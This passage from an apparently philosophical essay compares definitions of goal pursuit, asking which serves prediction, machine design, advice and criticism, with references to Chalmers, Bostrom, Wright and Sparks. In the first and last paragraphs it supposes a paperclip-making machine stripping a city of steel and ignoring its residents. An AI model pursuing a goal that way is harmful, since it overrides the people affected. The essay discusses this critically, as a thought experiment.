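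Chalmers recommends asking what we want to use a word for and then looking for a definition that serves that purpose. The optimal-pursuit definition is usually the most useful for predicting what an agent will do. If we know that a machine aims to make paperclips and believes that a city is full of steel, we can guess that it will try to take the steel. The definition works less well for predicting people, who often act against their own goals, as the scholar does.

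The definition that suits a designer depends on how sure she is of the goal. If she wants a furnace to stay at 900 degrees, she can build a controller that keeps it there as well as possible. If she might have specified the wrong goal, as Bostrom's programmers did, she has reason to want a machine that takes objections to its goal seriously. Such a machine is closer to the growth definition, but it might also abandon a good goal because of a bad argument. Wright and Sparks want machines to respond to reasons for and against ends, which requires more trust in the machine's judgement.

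The advice a person needs depends on what they are asking. A traveller who asks for the quickest train wants help with a goal she already has. If the man who wants revenge asks whether he should go through with it, a friend who only explains how best to do it hasn't answered him. She has to consider the reasons for and against revenge. If she can't tell whether those reasons are good enough, she can still advise him to listen to his niece.

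When we criticise people, we need to know what they have done wrong. The scholar's goals and beliefs are fine, so the useful criticism is that he isn't acting on them. The woman who works on malaria won't listen to objections, so we can criticise how she thinks without criticising her cause. But if a machine is stripping a city to make paperclips, we should criticise it for ignoring the people who live there, however efficient or open-minded it is.
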